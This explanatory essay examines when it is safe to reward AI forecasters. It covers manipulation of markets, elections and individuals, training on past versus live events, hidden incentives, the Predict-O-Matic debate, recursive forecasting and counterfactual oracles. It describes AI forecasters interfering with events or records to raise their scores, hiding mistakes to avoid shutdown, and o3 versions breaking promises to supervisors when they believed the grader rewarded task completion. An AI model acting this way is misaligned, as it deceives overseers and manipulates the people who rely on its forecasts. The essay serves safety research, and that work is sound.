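The safest time to ask an AI to predict a month's inflation figure is after the month has ended and before the agency publishes the figure. By then the prediction can't affect that month's prices, only how they are recorded. A question about inflation in two years is less safe, because a widely trusted forecast can affect wage demands and central bank decisions. Governments sometimes interfere with the record. For several years after 2007, Argentina's official inflation figures were well below independent estimates.

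Market prices respond much faster. A popular forecast can move a share's price, and a forecaster with money can move it by trading the share. Larger markets are somewhat safer, but traders appear to have briefly moved the price of Bitcoin to win bets. A monthly average of a large stock index is much harder to manipulate than the closing price of a small company.

Rewarding an AI for predicting prices becomes less safe as the AI becomes more capable, because a more accurate forecaster attracts more readers and a successful trader has more money to move the market.

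### Elections

A forecaster can influence an election by persuading voters, raising money or spreading rumours. The forecast itself can also affect turnout, donations and whether a weak candidate withdraws. These effects can help or hurt the predicted winner.

How safe it is to reward an AI for predicting an election depends heavily on the number of voters. If a candidate in a national election is two million votes ahead, an opponent must win over more than a million of that candidate's voters to change the result. In a council election with a margin of 30 votes, 16 are enough. A bot with a few readers has almost no influence on the national election but might affect the local one. A system that talks to millions of voters every day could affect both.

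Many countries protect the vote count well, with paper ballots, observers from rival parties and recounts. These measures make the count harder to falsify, but they don't stop a forecaster from persuading voters. Elections are therefore a poor choice for a widely read forecaster, and they would be a worse choice for a more capable one.

### The acts of one person or firm

One decision is usually easier to influence than a million. A chief executive who reads that she has an 80% chance of resigning may resign sooner, or stay to prove the forecaster wrong. An AI with an email account could also influence her by sending a job offer, a rumour or a truthful article at the right moment.

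InGame, a gambling news site, reported that the CFTC staff advisory from March covers contracts "based on the actions of a single individual or small group". JD Supra gives sports referees' decisions as an example. Referees at least have to follow rules and are filmed, whereas a company can often change its launch date without explaining why.

A group's decision is not necessarily safer than one person's, because a single member can decide a close vote. Safety also depends on whether the forecaster works for the people involved. A system that drafts a company's plans has far more influence on its launch date than one that only reads its press releases.

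These questions are among the least safe for any forecaster that can contact the people involved. A more capable forecaster is more dangerous, because knowing more about a person makes it easier to persuade them. The record of the outcome can also be unreliable, since the company often announces the outcome itself.

### The progress of AI and the forecaster's own future

Suppose a developer asks an AI whether it will score above 80% on a programming test next month. If it predicts that it won't, it can make the prediction come true by answering badly. Predicting a high score gives it a reason to work harder, but also to cheat. Like the software worker who predicts a completion date, the AI controls the work that decides the outcome.

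The problem also arises with other systems. A model that writes training code could influence how well its successor performs, and if it helps grade the successor's answers, it can also influence the recorded result. While one copy of the model makes the forecast, other copies may be doing this work throughout the company, and taking away the forecasting copy's email account would not restrict them.

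Questions about whether a developer will replace, retrain or shut down the forecaster are even worse. The people who read the forecast make the decision, and the forecaster may have reasons other than its score to care about the outcome. If it predicts that the developer will keep it, it can make that outcome more likely by being unusually helpful or by hiding its mistakes.

Readers can also affect AI progress, since a confident forecast that a technical approach will succeed may attract researchers and money to it. AI progress is the subject most closely tied to the forecaster's capability, because a more capable forecaster can do more of the research it is predicting. Past test results are still safe to use if the developer has locked away the scores.

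### Choosing the question

The wording of a question can affect its safety more than its subject does. If a hurricane is two days from the coast, for example, a forecaster would need something like the huge drying operation in the simulation to change the wind speed at landfall. But it might be able to change the number of deaths just by publishing a forecast. Thousands of people may leave and survive if it predicts many deaths, while some may stay at home and drown if it predicts very few.

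The death toll is also recorded less reliably than wind speed. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the official toll stayed at 64 for months, until the government raised it to 2,975 after a new study. Someone had to decide which later deaths to attribute to the storm. Measuring wind speed involves some judgement too, but meteorologists can compare measurements from aircraft, satellites and instruments on the ground.

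A developer could reward an AI for forecasting wind speed correctly and also ask it to predict the number of deaths, without rewarding that second prediction. Emergency planners would still get an estimate of deaths, though training would do less to improve it.

Wording has the same effect in sports, even within a single match. In its June proposal, the CFTC looked favourably on contracts about final scores, tournament advancement and total statistics for a player or team, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*. The March advisory treated injuries and referees' calls as manipulation risks. A player can easily miss one shot on purpose, but usually can't decide the final score alone. A player's season total is harder to manipulate than a single shot but easier than a final score.

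An AI has less reason to interfere with an event when less reward depends on it, but a developer has to add up the reward from every question that depends on the same event. Raising the probability of an interest-rate cut from 50% to 90% earns 0.16 Brier points on one question, or 160 points if the training set contains 1,000 versions of that question. In its notice, the CFTC raises the same issue for human traders when it asks how exchanges should combine one person's positions across similar contracts.

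A short wait between the forecast and the event is usually safer because it leaves less time to act, but a short measurement period is usually more dangerous, as with the bets on cryptocurrency prices. Heating a thermometer by 4°C for 12 minutes can change the day's highest temperature, but it adds only about 0.001°C to the month's average. A good question might therefore ask in late May about the average temperature in June.

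Several independent records make an outcome harder to falsify only under some scoring rules. If the outcome is the middle reading from three weather stations, someone who wants to falsify it has to alter at least two. But if the answer is "yes" whenever any station passes 30°C, adding stations makes cheating easier, because altering any one of them is enough. The records must also come from separate instruments, since three websites that copy the same thermometer provide only one record.

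*Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that the betting site Kalshi now uses data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather contracts. A professional data provider may be much harder to fool than one exposed thermometer. But if the provider's database alone decides the outcome, someone who breaks into it could change the outcome without tampering with any thermometers.

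### The cost of keeping to safe events

Many of the most useful forecasts concern human decisions. Governments want to know whether a neighbour will invade, and businesses want to know whether a competitor will cut its prices. These forecasts are useful because people can act on them, but those actions can also change the event.

Existing prediction markets give some idea of how much would be lost by excluding events that depend on human choices. The CFTC lists markets on financial indices, economic indicators, weather, politics, international events, science and culture, current events and sport. Weather is the only one of these in which human choices usually play little part. According to Mondaq's *Prediction Markets Under the Microscope*, contracts that depend on one person or a small group make up "a significant share" of the political and geopolitical markets behind the industry's growth.

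Weather is still a large subject. Gil reports that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category grew by 500% in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion a year. A developer could get thousands of training questions from it, and many more from mathematics and archives. But a model that learns to predict rainfall may not learn much about coalition talks. Rewarding only forecasts of safe events will probably produce weaker forecasts on the subjects that matter most to governments and businesses. Developers who also reward forecasts of human decisions need another way to remove the gain from influencing those decisions.

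The table gives the answers for an AI forecaster with web access, an email account, a small budget and some public readers.

| Kind of event | Influence by acting | Influence through readers | Altering the record | Effect of greater capability | Safe to reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already happened | None | None on the event | Possible if the record is unfinished or within reach | Better hacking and forgery | Yes, with a locked copy of the record |
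| Mathematics and fixed computations | None | None | Possible through bugs in the checker | Finds subtler bugs | Yes, with independent checks |
| Asteroid paths | None at present | A warning of a distant impact may prompt a deflection | Very hard | Could matter over decades if it gains access to spacecraft | Yes for flybys within weeks |
| Weather | Slight, mainly local rain | Almost none | Easy at a single station | Better forecasts also make steering easier | Yes for most short-range questions with several stations |
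| Earthquakes | None on large ones, some on small ones | Almost none | Hard for large ones | More influence over drilling and pumping | Yes for large ones |
| Epidemics | Some, through advice and rumours | Strong | Counts depend on testing | Could help cause an outbreak | Rarely |
| Official statistics | Slight for national figures | Grows with the time horizon | Depends on the agency | More influence on policy and expectations | Yes once the period has ended, if the agency is reliable |
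| Market prices | Strong for small markets and brief moments | Strong if investors trust the forecast | Hard at large exchanges | More money and more followers | Only long averages in large markets, for a forecaster with few readers |
| Elections | Slight in national races, stronger in local ones | Depends on the audience | Hard where observers and recounts exist | Better persuasion | Only for a little-known forecaster in a large race |
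| One person or firm | Strong | Strong if the person reads it | Often under the firm's control | Better persuasion | No, unless it can't reach the people involved |
| AI progress and its own future | Strong, including through copies | Strong among developers | Possible if it helps with grading | Directly increases its influence | No, except for past results |

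## Does training on past events or short horizons remove the incentive?

Developers mostly train AI forecasters on events that have already happened, because they don't have to wait for the outcomes. A past event can't change in response to a forecast, so a model can't earn more reward during training by interfering with it. How the model behaves when people later ask it about unresolved events depends on what it learned from the past ones.

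### Learning from old questions

The trainer takes a question whose answer is known, picks a cutoff date before the outcome and hides everything published after that date. The event must also be more recent than the text the model originally learned from, or the model might have memorized the outcome. The model makes several independent attempts at the question, each ending in a probability. A program scores each attempt against the stored outcome, subtracts the group's average score and adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely. Every forecaster described here was trained with some version of this algorithm, which is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

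In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news reports. They used the log reward to train an open model, Qwen3-32B, to answer them using only articles from before the cutoff. On 293 Metaculus questions from a later period, the model's Brier error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model with seven times as many parameters but without this training scored 0.211. The trained model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell by half to 0.10.

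Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged how each event had turned out before training began, without being shown the forecasts. The forecaster therefore couldn't earn reward by writing reasoning that persuades the judge. The judge's mistakes add noise to the reward, but the forecaster can't cause them.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaBet, a system that also learns to do its own research. The model can search an archive of news articles, read them and run Python code. It forecasts each event as of several dates, using only articles that existed by each date, so 1,028 Polymarket events provided 3,965 training tasks. It is trained with the Brier reward and small penalties for badly formatted answers.

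Training reduced the model's error on later Polymarket events from 0.731 to 0.626. (The error is the sum of the squared errors for all possible answers, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771.) Training with only one date per event reduced the error only to 0.668. Searching the archive gives the model information but can't change the event. The model could improperly affect its score only if its code could alter the stored outcomes.

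In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model trains on 2,113 questions about past events but searches the live web. Three filters are meant to hide the answers. One blocks betting sites, another removes results dated after the cutoff, and then Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, checks what remains. If a page revealing who had won an election got through, the model would learn to look up answers, which is useless for real forecasting. But the leak wouldn't give the model a way to influence the outcome. Opening a page also sends a request to a real website, which might conceivably have some effect there, but it couldn't change the outcome that the trainers had already stored.

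The training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its search attempts per question from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, its mean squared error was 0.254, slightly lower than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. But the task was hard, because Afifi and colleagues left out questions that traders considered nearly settled and hid the market price from the models.

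In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) rewarded models for matching the current Polymarket prices of 512 open questions, so he didn't have to use past events or wait for new ones to resolve. The price serves as the outcome record. If the trainer stores it before asking, the forecaster gains nothing by changing either the price or the event, but a forecaster with money could move a price that the trainer looked up afterwards. The model also learns the market's mistakes, as it would learn those of a panel of experts.

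### When the algorithm changes the reward

Even with a proper scoring rule and a fixed outcome, training doesn't necessarily favour honest forecasts. The usual version of GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, and Ye and colleagues prove that this can change the probability that training pushes the model to report.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's attempts are all close to 70%. If the event happens, each extra percentage point in a forecast raises the Brier reward by about 0.006. If it doesn't happen, each point lowers the reward by about 0.014. The second case should therefore affect the model more than twice as much as the first, but dividing by the spread of the rewards makes them count the same. With many attempts, training pushes the forecasts up as if the event's chance were about 84%. As the forecasts rise, that apparent chance rises too, towards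 100%.

AlphaBet and Future-as-Label leave out the division. When Ye and colleagues put it back, their model became overconfident and its scores got worse, although it picked the most likely answer about as often. A developer therefore has to examine the whole training procedure, as well as the scoring formula, to know what a forecaster gains from some behaviour.

### Live training

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that haven't happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, the system collects up to 500 questions that should have an answer by the next day, and the model searches the web and makes its forecasts. At 8.30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days, and accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally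 improved.

One example question is whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The Paris bets were on the same kind of question, and whoever warmed the thermometer there needed only minutes to do it. In FutureWorld, the model answers before the outcome is recorded, so the outcome could still be influenced. But nobody needs to read the forecasts during the day, and the model's only tool is a Google search, which has almost no effect on the weather in Dallas.

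This protection depends entirely on the model's lack of influence, so it could end if the developers gave the model an email account or published its forecasts each evening. A 24-hour wait rules out slow ways of influencing the outcome, such as building a political campaign, but not a message to someone about to make a decision.

Comparing several attempts at the same question weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and three attempts forecast 60%, while a fourth uses a tool to make the event certain. If the fourth also forecasts 60%, all four earn −0.16 and the fourth gains no advantage. If it forecasts 100%, it earns 0, which is 0.12 above the group's average. GRPO would then reinforce both the interference and the 100% forecast.

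The system also discards questions whose outcomes it can't find in time, which was 35.65% of questions over five days. This could give a forecaster another incentive, which is to delay the report of an outcome it predicted badly and so avoid the penalty. A model that can only search has little chance of causing such a delay, but a model that helps publish the results would have a better chance.

### Incentives that training can hide

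A learner may show no response to an incentive for years and then respond to it after a small change in training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces terms for this. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough ability and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

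In one of two very simple tests, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The program can therefore make its next task easier by scoring worse now.

In the other test, the program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The table shows the program's reward in each round.

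| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round. But a program that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A program designed to maximize only its score in the current round should defect, even though cooperating would raise its score in later rounds.

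Ordinary training almost always produced this short-sighted behaviour. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often behaved in ways that lowered their current score but improved later conditions. The reward was unchanged, but learners that happened to improve their own later conditions scored better at the next comparison and were less likely to be replaced.

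Q-learning, another common method, also learned to cooperate without any selection between learners. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore future rewards. When a learner usually repeats its last move, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves, so it can credit the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from its sacrifice. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in both tests, except in some runs with small populations. The remedy didn't work well in a larger simulation of a news recommendation service, where population-based training increased accuracy but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster.

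Developers of forecasters also choose between models. Ye and colleagues chose the final version of AlphaBet using its results on a separate set of past events, which no version could have influenced. Copying the winner of a live contest such as the Metaculus Cup would lack this protection, because entrants could influence the events they predict.

The programs in these experiments were tiny, and the environments made interference easy to discover. A large model may need far more training to learn to interfere, or it may work out from general knowledge that interference is possible. The studies of forecaster training described above mainly measured forecast quality, which can't show whether a model would influence an event if it could.

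### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

In 2019 AI safety researchers argued about whether ordinary training would produce a predictor that looks for self-fulfilling forecasts. The discussion began with Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* recounts how the machine in the story is supposed to maximise accuracy but ends up interfering with the world. For example, share prices follow its predictions, and many people vote according to them.

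In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John Maxwell argued that such a machine wouldn't seek self-fulfilling forecasts by default. The machine might know that a device called the Predict-O-Matic exists and is usually right, but treat it like any other object. It also can't use its answer as evidence while it is still working it out. Maxwell compared the machine to a neuroscience student, who has a brain but still has to learn how brains work.

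Evan Hubinger replied that training tends to favour simple models. A predictor that knows about itself would store the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its picture of the world, unless it used the same machinery for both. He argued that sharing the machinery would be simpler, and that the model would then identify the predictor in its picture of the world as itself. Maxwell objected that a model can be good at predicting its own outputs without being aware that they are its own.

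Lukas Finnveden thought the model's view of itself mattered less than which models training selects. If predictions can affect the outcomes used in training, a model that finds self-fulfilling forecasts will be right more often, and training will favour it. But he agreed that a model trained only on data it can't affect, and then left unchanged, probably wouldn't behave this way. Developers train forecasters on past events like this.

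Demski added that a forecaster can arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. He imagined someone who often asks the forecaster what they will do next and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the forecaster is retrained on it, and the new predictions make the behaviour more regular still. Repeated retraining can reach a stable forecast this way, and a forecaster that anticipates the process could give that forecast immediately.

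Maxwell reports in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* that he awarded the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, whose counterexample doesn't require the machine to recognise itself. In it, the machine believes that a certain metal box always makes the self-fulfilling forecast that will lead to the most paperclips. The owner asks the machine how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The machine reasons that the owner's efforts to protect the records will depend on what the box forecasts. A low probability would make the owner give up on digital records and buy paper and paperclips, so the box will give the lowest forecast that makes itself true. The machine gives the same answer without realising that it is the box, and the answer proves correct.

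A machine would have no obvious reason to come to believe this about the box. But the example shows that a strange belief about a forecaster can make itself true, so training for accuracy wouldn't necessarily correct it.

Maxwell's view was more plausible for 2019 models than it is for current ones. He pointed out that training data usually contained no information about the model or the algorithm that trains it. Language models now learn from large amounts of text about language models, and some reason about how their answers will be scored.

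### From safe events to open ones

Of two forecasters trained on the same questions about past events, one might learn to estimate probabilities from evidence and the other to do whatever it expects to earn a high score. They would give the same answers in training, because honest estimation is the only way to score well on an event nobody can change. They may act differently when someone gives them an email account and asks whether a supplier will deliver on Friday, because the second might email the supplier to influence the delivery and improve its score.

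*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case of this problem. A program earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and both behaviors earned the same reward until someone moved the coin.

Their own study tests whether language models do what they believe the grader rewards when users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that improved its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while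 OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish a programming task only by using it. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had been told would earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

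The researchers found a similar effect with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. This model chose the style its grader supposedly preferred much more consistently than the original model did. The difference between its two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

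These results don't show that AI forecasters seek reward. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, mainly programming, and note that a model can follow its grader in one setting and ignore it in another. The invented documents may also have had side effects. In the earlier version of o3, both sets made broken promises much rarer. Cheating is often possible in programming tasks, so some of the training may have rewarded cheating directly, which can't happen with well-protected past events.

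The study shows that a model can learn to pursue reward in general from tasks meant to teach something more specific. Most AI forecasters start as general models that have already had a lot of reinforcement learning, often on programming. Training them on a few thousand questions about past events may not change any tendency to pursue reward that they already have, even if every question is safe.

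A developer could apply the same method to a forecaster by giving two copies of it different documents. One copy's documents would describe a grader that scores live forecasts against real outcomes, and the other's would describe a grader that ignores live forecasts. Both copies would then forecast events in a simulated office where they could send emails or change a schedule. If only the copy that expected a score interfered with events, it would probably be doing so for the reward. If neither copy interfered, the result would be less informative, because the model might have recognised the simulation or failed to notice that it could interfere.

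If a reward-seeking forecaster believed that nobody would ever score its forecast, it would have no reason to interfere with the event, but it would also have no reason to forecast accurately. The same problem arises when the score will arrive too late for the forecaster to care about it.

### Short-sighted forecasters

A myopic forecaster maximizes only its reward on the present question or within a short period. If it maximizes only its reward on the present question, it won't lower its score today to make tomorrow's questions easier, but it can still gain by changing the event it is asked about. If it maximizes only the next month's reward, it gains nothing from rigging an election three months away or from predicting it correctly.

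Giving a model only short-term rewards isn't enough to make it myopic. The Q-learning program was supposed to ignore future rewards but often behaved as if they mattered. In one version of AlphaBet, the model keeps a notebook from one forecast date to the next, and each forecast earns only its own score. Notes that help with later dates therefore earn no direct reward, and Ye and colleagues suggest this may be why the notebook didn't improve the results. Scoring each forecast separately still wouldn't remove the gain from changing a live event, because the forecasts for every date are scored against the same final outcome.

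*Recursive forecasting*, by Arun, is a proposal for getting long-term forecasts from myopic models, published by Redwood Research in April 2026. Arun imagines a model called Requiem in August 2032. Its forecasts for the next few weeks are excellent, but its polished reasoning about an election on 7 November turns out to be poor. In training, the developers had always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered. They could check short-term forecasts against real outcomes in that time, but they had another model grade the long-term ones on how good they looked. Requiem therefore learned to make its long-term forecasts look impressive.

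Arun replaces the long forecast with a chain of short ones. In August the model predicts what its September forecast will be, in September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election result. It receives each reward about a month after the prediction. If the model will try to match its October forecast in September, and the result in October, then its best answer in August is also an honest forecast of the result.

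An example shows how this divides both the uncertainty and the incentive to interfere. Suppose that in August a candidate has a 60% chance of winning. News will move that chance by 10 percentage points by September and by another 20 points by October. Each move is equally likely to be up or down. The table shows an honest forecaster's average squared error.

| Date of forecast | What the model predicts | Average squared error |
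|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September forecast | 0.01 |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 0.04 |
| 7 October | The election result | 0.19 |

The errors add up to 0.24, the same as for a single August forecast of the result. An honest forecaster's expected error is also the most it could gain by interfering, so a forecaster that makes only the August forecast could gain up to 0.24 points by controlling the election. In the chain, a model that cares only about its next reward could gain at most 0.01 in August but 0.19 in October. The chain therefore removes most of the early incentive but leaves most of the total in the final month, when the model has less time to act on it. If the model also cared about its later copies' rewards, it would have the full 0.24-point incentive from the beginning.

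### Conditions for a chain of forecasts

Arun proposes recursive forecasting but reports no experiments. The method depends on developers still controlling the reward when the real outcome arrives. If they ask whether AI systems will take control from people, the model may expect those systems to control its later rewards, and give the answers it expects them to reward. Measuring the outcome shortly before a takeover wouldn't solve this, because rewards expected soon afterwards could still influence the last forecaster. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will be settled well before any takeover.

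Developers also have to measure the outcome reliably. In one of Arun's examples, a model forecasts which method will work best for finding hidden flaws in AI systems, and the developers judge the methods on systems where they planted the flaws themselves. The model is then rewarded for recommending whatever method works on those test systems, even if that method misses real flaws. Arun also warns against training another AI to achieve whatever the chain forecasts as a good result, because that AI might learn to tamper with the measurements.

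The model must believe the developers will carry out the plan. If it thinks the exercise is only a test, it may go back to giving answers that look good immediately. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to models. Rewarding only some of the forecasts might work almost as well, as long as the model believes it has a real chance of being rewarded.

A small bias can grow along the chain. Suppose each copy of the model favors optimistic answers enough to add two percentage points, and predicts that the next copy will do the same. With three forecasts, the August answer would be six points too high. Under the log reward, the bias can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Training should reduce it, because it compares each forecast with the next one and penalizes consistent errors. A mistake that affects only the final forecast, such as misunderstanding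 the polls, doesn't grow this way.

Finally, the forecast mustn't have much effect on the outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a shared forecaster whether their competitors will keep releasing new systems cautiously. It predicts that most of them will speed up. Each company decides it can't risk being the only slow one and speeds up too, so the forecast comes true largely because they read it.

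The problem may become much harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. In the election example, a copy of Requiem that spent October writing campaign messages could make the result match its forecast. The developers could use the model only for forecasting, but they would lose its other work for the three months until the election.

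## Can reward be limited to forecasts that nobody reads?

A developer who trains a forecaster on live events and also publishes its forecasts rewards it for whatever influence those forecasts have on the events. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the forecaster only for a few randomly chosen forecasts that nobody reads, and letting people read the rest. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, because the forecaster answers as if nobody will see its answer.

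### How the counterfactual oracle works

Each question goes through four steps:

1. The forecaster submits its forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the forecast. The hiding event, E, might have a chance of 1%.
3. If E occurs, the forecast stays in locked storage. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the forecast using a proper scoring rule.
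4. If E doesn't occur, the forecaster gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do people read the forecast.

The reward is I_E × R, where R is the ordinary score and I_E is 1 if the forecast stays hidden (event E) and 0 otherwise. Only hidden forecasts affect the forecaster's average reward, and they can't influence readers. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting P(yes | E), the probability that the answer is yes if nobody reads the forecast.

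Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a company's shares will close above $50 on Friday. Traders put the chance at 20%, but the forecaster has worked out that it is 40%. If traders read a forecast above 20%, they buy shares, and each ten percentage points above 20% adds six points to the real chance. A published forecast of *p* therefore makes the chance 0.4 + 0.6(*p* − 0.2). The table compares the average Brier rewards.

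| Forecast | Chance if traders read it | Reward if every forecast is public and counts | Reward if only the hidden 1% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | −0.264 | −0.0024 |
| 70% | 70% | −0.210 | −0.0033 |
| 100% | 88% | −0.120 | −0.0060 |

Under ordinary scoring, the forecaster earns the most by announcing 100%. With a counterfactual oracle, a forecast of 100% would still push up the share price whenever traders read it, but the forecaster would earn nothing in those cases. When the forecast is hidden, the chance stays at 40%, so exaggerating only lowers the score.

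The forecaster must be unable to influence or predict the draw that decides whether its forecast is published or hidden. A hidden forecast earns a Brier reward, which is never positive, and a published one earns zero, so a forecaster that could influence the draw would have an incentive to get its forecast published. If it could predict that people would read a forecast, every answer would earn zero and it would have no reason to be honest.

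Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, therefore stresses that the draw should come after the forecast. The hidden forecasts are then a random sample of all the forecasts, so a forecaster can't behave well only on the ones that earn reward. Dai describes the design as ordinary supervised learning that never stops, which lets the forecaster adapt as the world changes, as it couldn't if it were trained only on past events.

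### Motive without means

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw a separate diagram for each result of the draw. In the terms used earlier, the paths are:

- **Published forecast:** decision → readers → event → record. No arrow leads to the reward, which is always zero.
- **Hidden forecast:** decision → reward, and event → record → reward. No arrow leads from the decision to readers.

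A forecaster can influence the event through a public forecast but gains nothing by doing so. If the forecast is hidden, the forecaster would gain from a more predictable event but can't use the forecast to make the event more predictable. Neither diagram has a path from the decision through the event to the reward, so there is no control incentive.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows both cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the forecast in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other, where nobody reads it. The random draw is a practical way to find out what happens in the second copy.

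### What a hidden forecast costs

If each forecast has a 1% chance of being hidden, a developer has to ask 100 questions on average to get one score, and 299 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Future-as-Label trained its model on 5,120 questions about past events. Getting as many scores from a counterfactual oracle would take about 512,000 live questions. A 10% chance of hiding would reduce this to 51,200, but users would then lose one forecast in ten.

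Rubi and Johannes also point out that the forecaster can't learn from what happens after its published forecasts. A developer could save time by training it on past events first and using hidden forecasts only to keep it up to date. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions to share one draw, so scores come in batches, but there is still only one score per hundred questions on average.

Hiding a forecast can also harm the people who needed it. In the intensive care example, ordinary scoring favoured a forecast just too low to trigger the extra care that cuts patients' risk of death from 90% to 20%. A counterfactual oracle would report 90%, the risk if nobody reads the forecast, so nearly all these patients would get the extra care. But 100 out of 10,000 such patients would have their forecasts hidden, and no hospital should accept that, because about 70 of them would die who would have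 lived with the extra care.

It may be possible to avoid hiding any real forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a general method in which a system learns a model of the world, then plans in a copy of that model from which the designers have deleted the paths through which the system should not gain. For a forecaster, they could edit the copy so that nobody reads the forecast, while real people read every one and all the patients get their care. But the forecaster would rely on its model's estimate of what happens without a forecast, and there would be no hidden cases to check that estimate against.

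### A forecast about a different world

The honest forecast in the share example is 40%, but publishing it raises the chance to 52%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the same effect with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the profits range from 0 to 25. If investors see it, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The honest fixed point, where the published forecast matches the resulting profit, would be 10.5.

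The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. At that point, its published forecasts still had a mean squared error of about 19, which means they typically missed by more than 4 when the average original profit was 12.5.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, sees a basic flaw in forecasts that assume nobody will read them. Anyone who reads such a forecast knows that the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast describes what would have happened if nobody had read it, rather than what will happen.

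Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Officials deciding whether to impose social distancing need to know what will happen if they don't. No published forecast could be correct in that example, but a counterfactual oracle could correctly predict that an outbreak is certain without distancing. The oracle is less useful to an investor who buys shares after everyone has read the forecast, because it predicts what would happen if nobody had read it. For events that readers barely affect, such as tomorrow's weather, the probability is almost the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

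The forecaster may also be able to estimate how much the outcome would change if people read its forecast. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adapts the design to a system that has no reward and predicts the next item in a series of observations. When the operators hide a prediction, they add an erasure message to the series. The system always predicts what would come next if that message were there, even when people will read the prediction. The operators can also ask for a prediction without the message and compare the two. In the share example, the system might answer 40% with the message and 70% without it. That gap would be a sign that a published forecast could move the market, but the operators would have to keep the 70% answer from traders.

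Heitzig would rather have the forecaster describe the world in which people read its answer. Several forecasts can often be correct in that world, so Heitzig proposes a fixed rule that makes the forecaster report a range instead of choosing one. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability if the forecaster says nothing to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast for its own effect. For the shares, the probability is 40% if the forecaster says nothing. A forecast of 40% raises it to 52%, a forecast of 52% raises it to about 59%, and further corrections lead to 70%. The forecaster would therefore report 40–70%.

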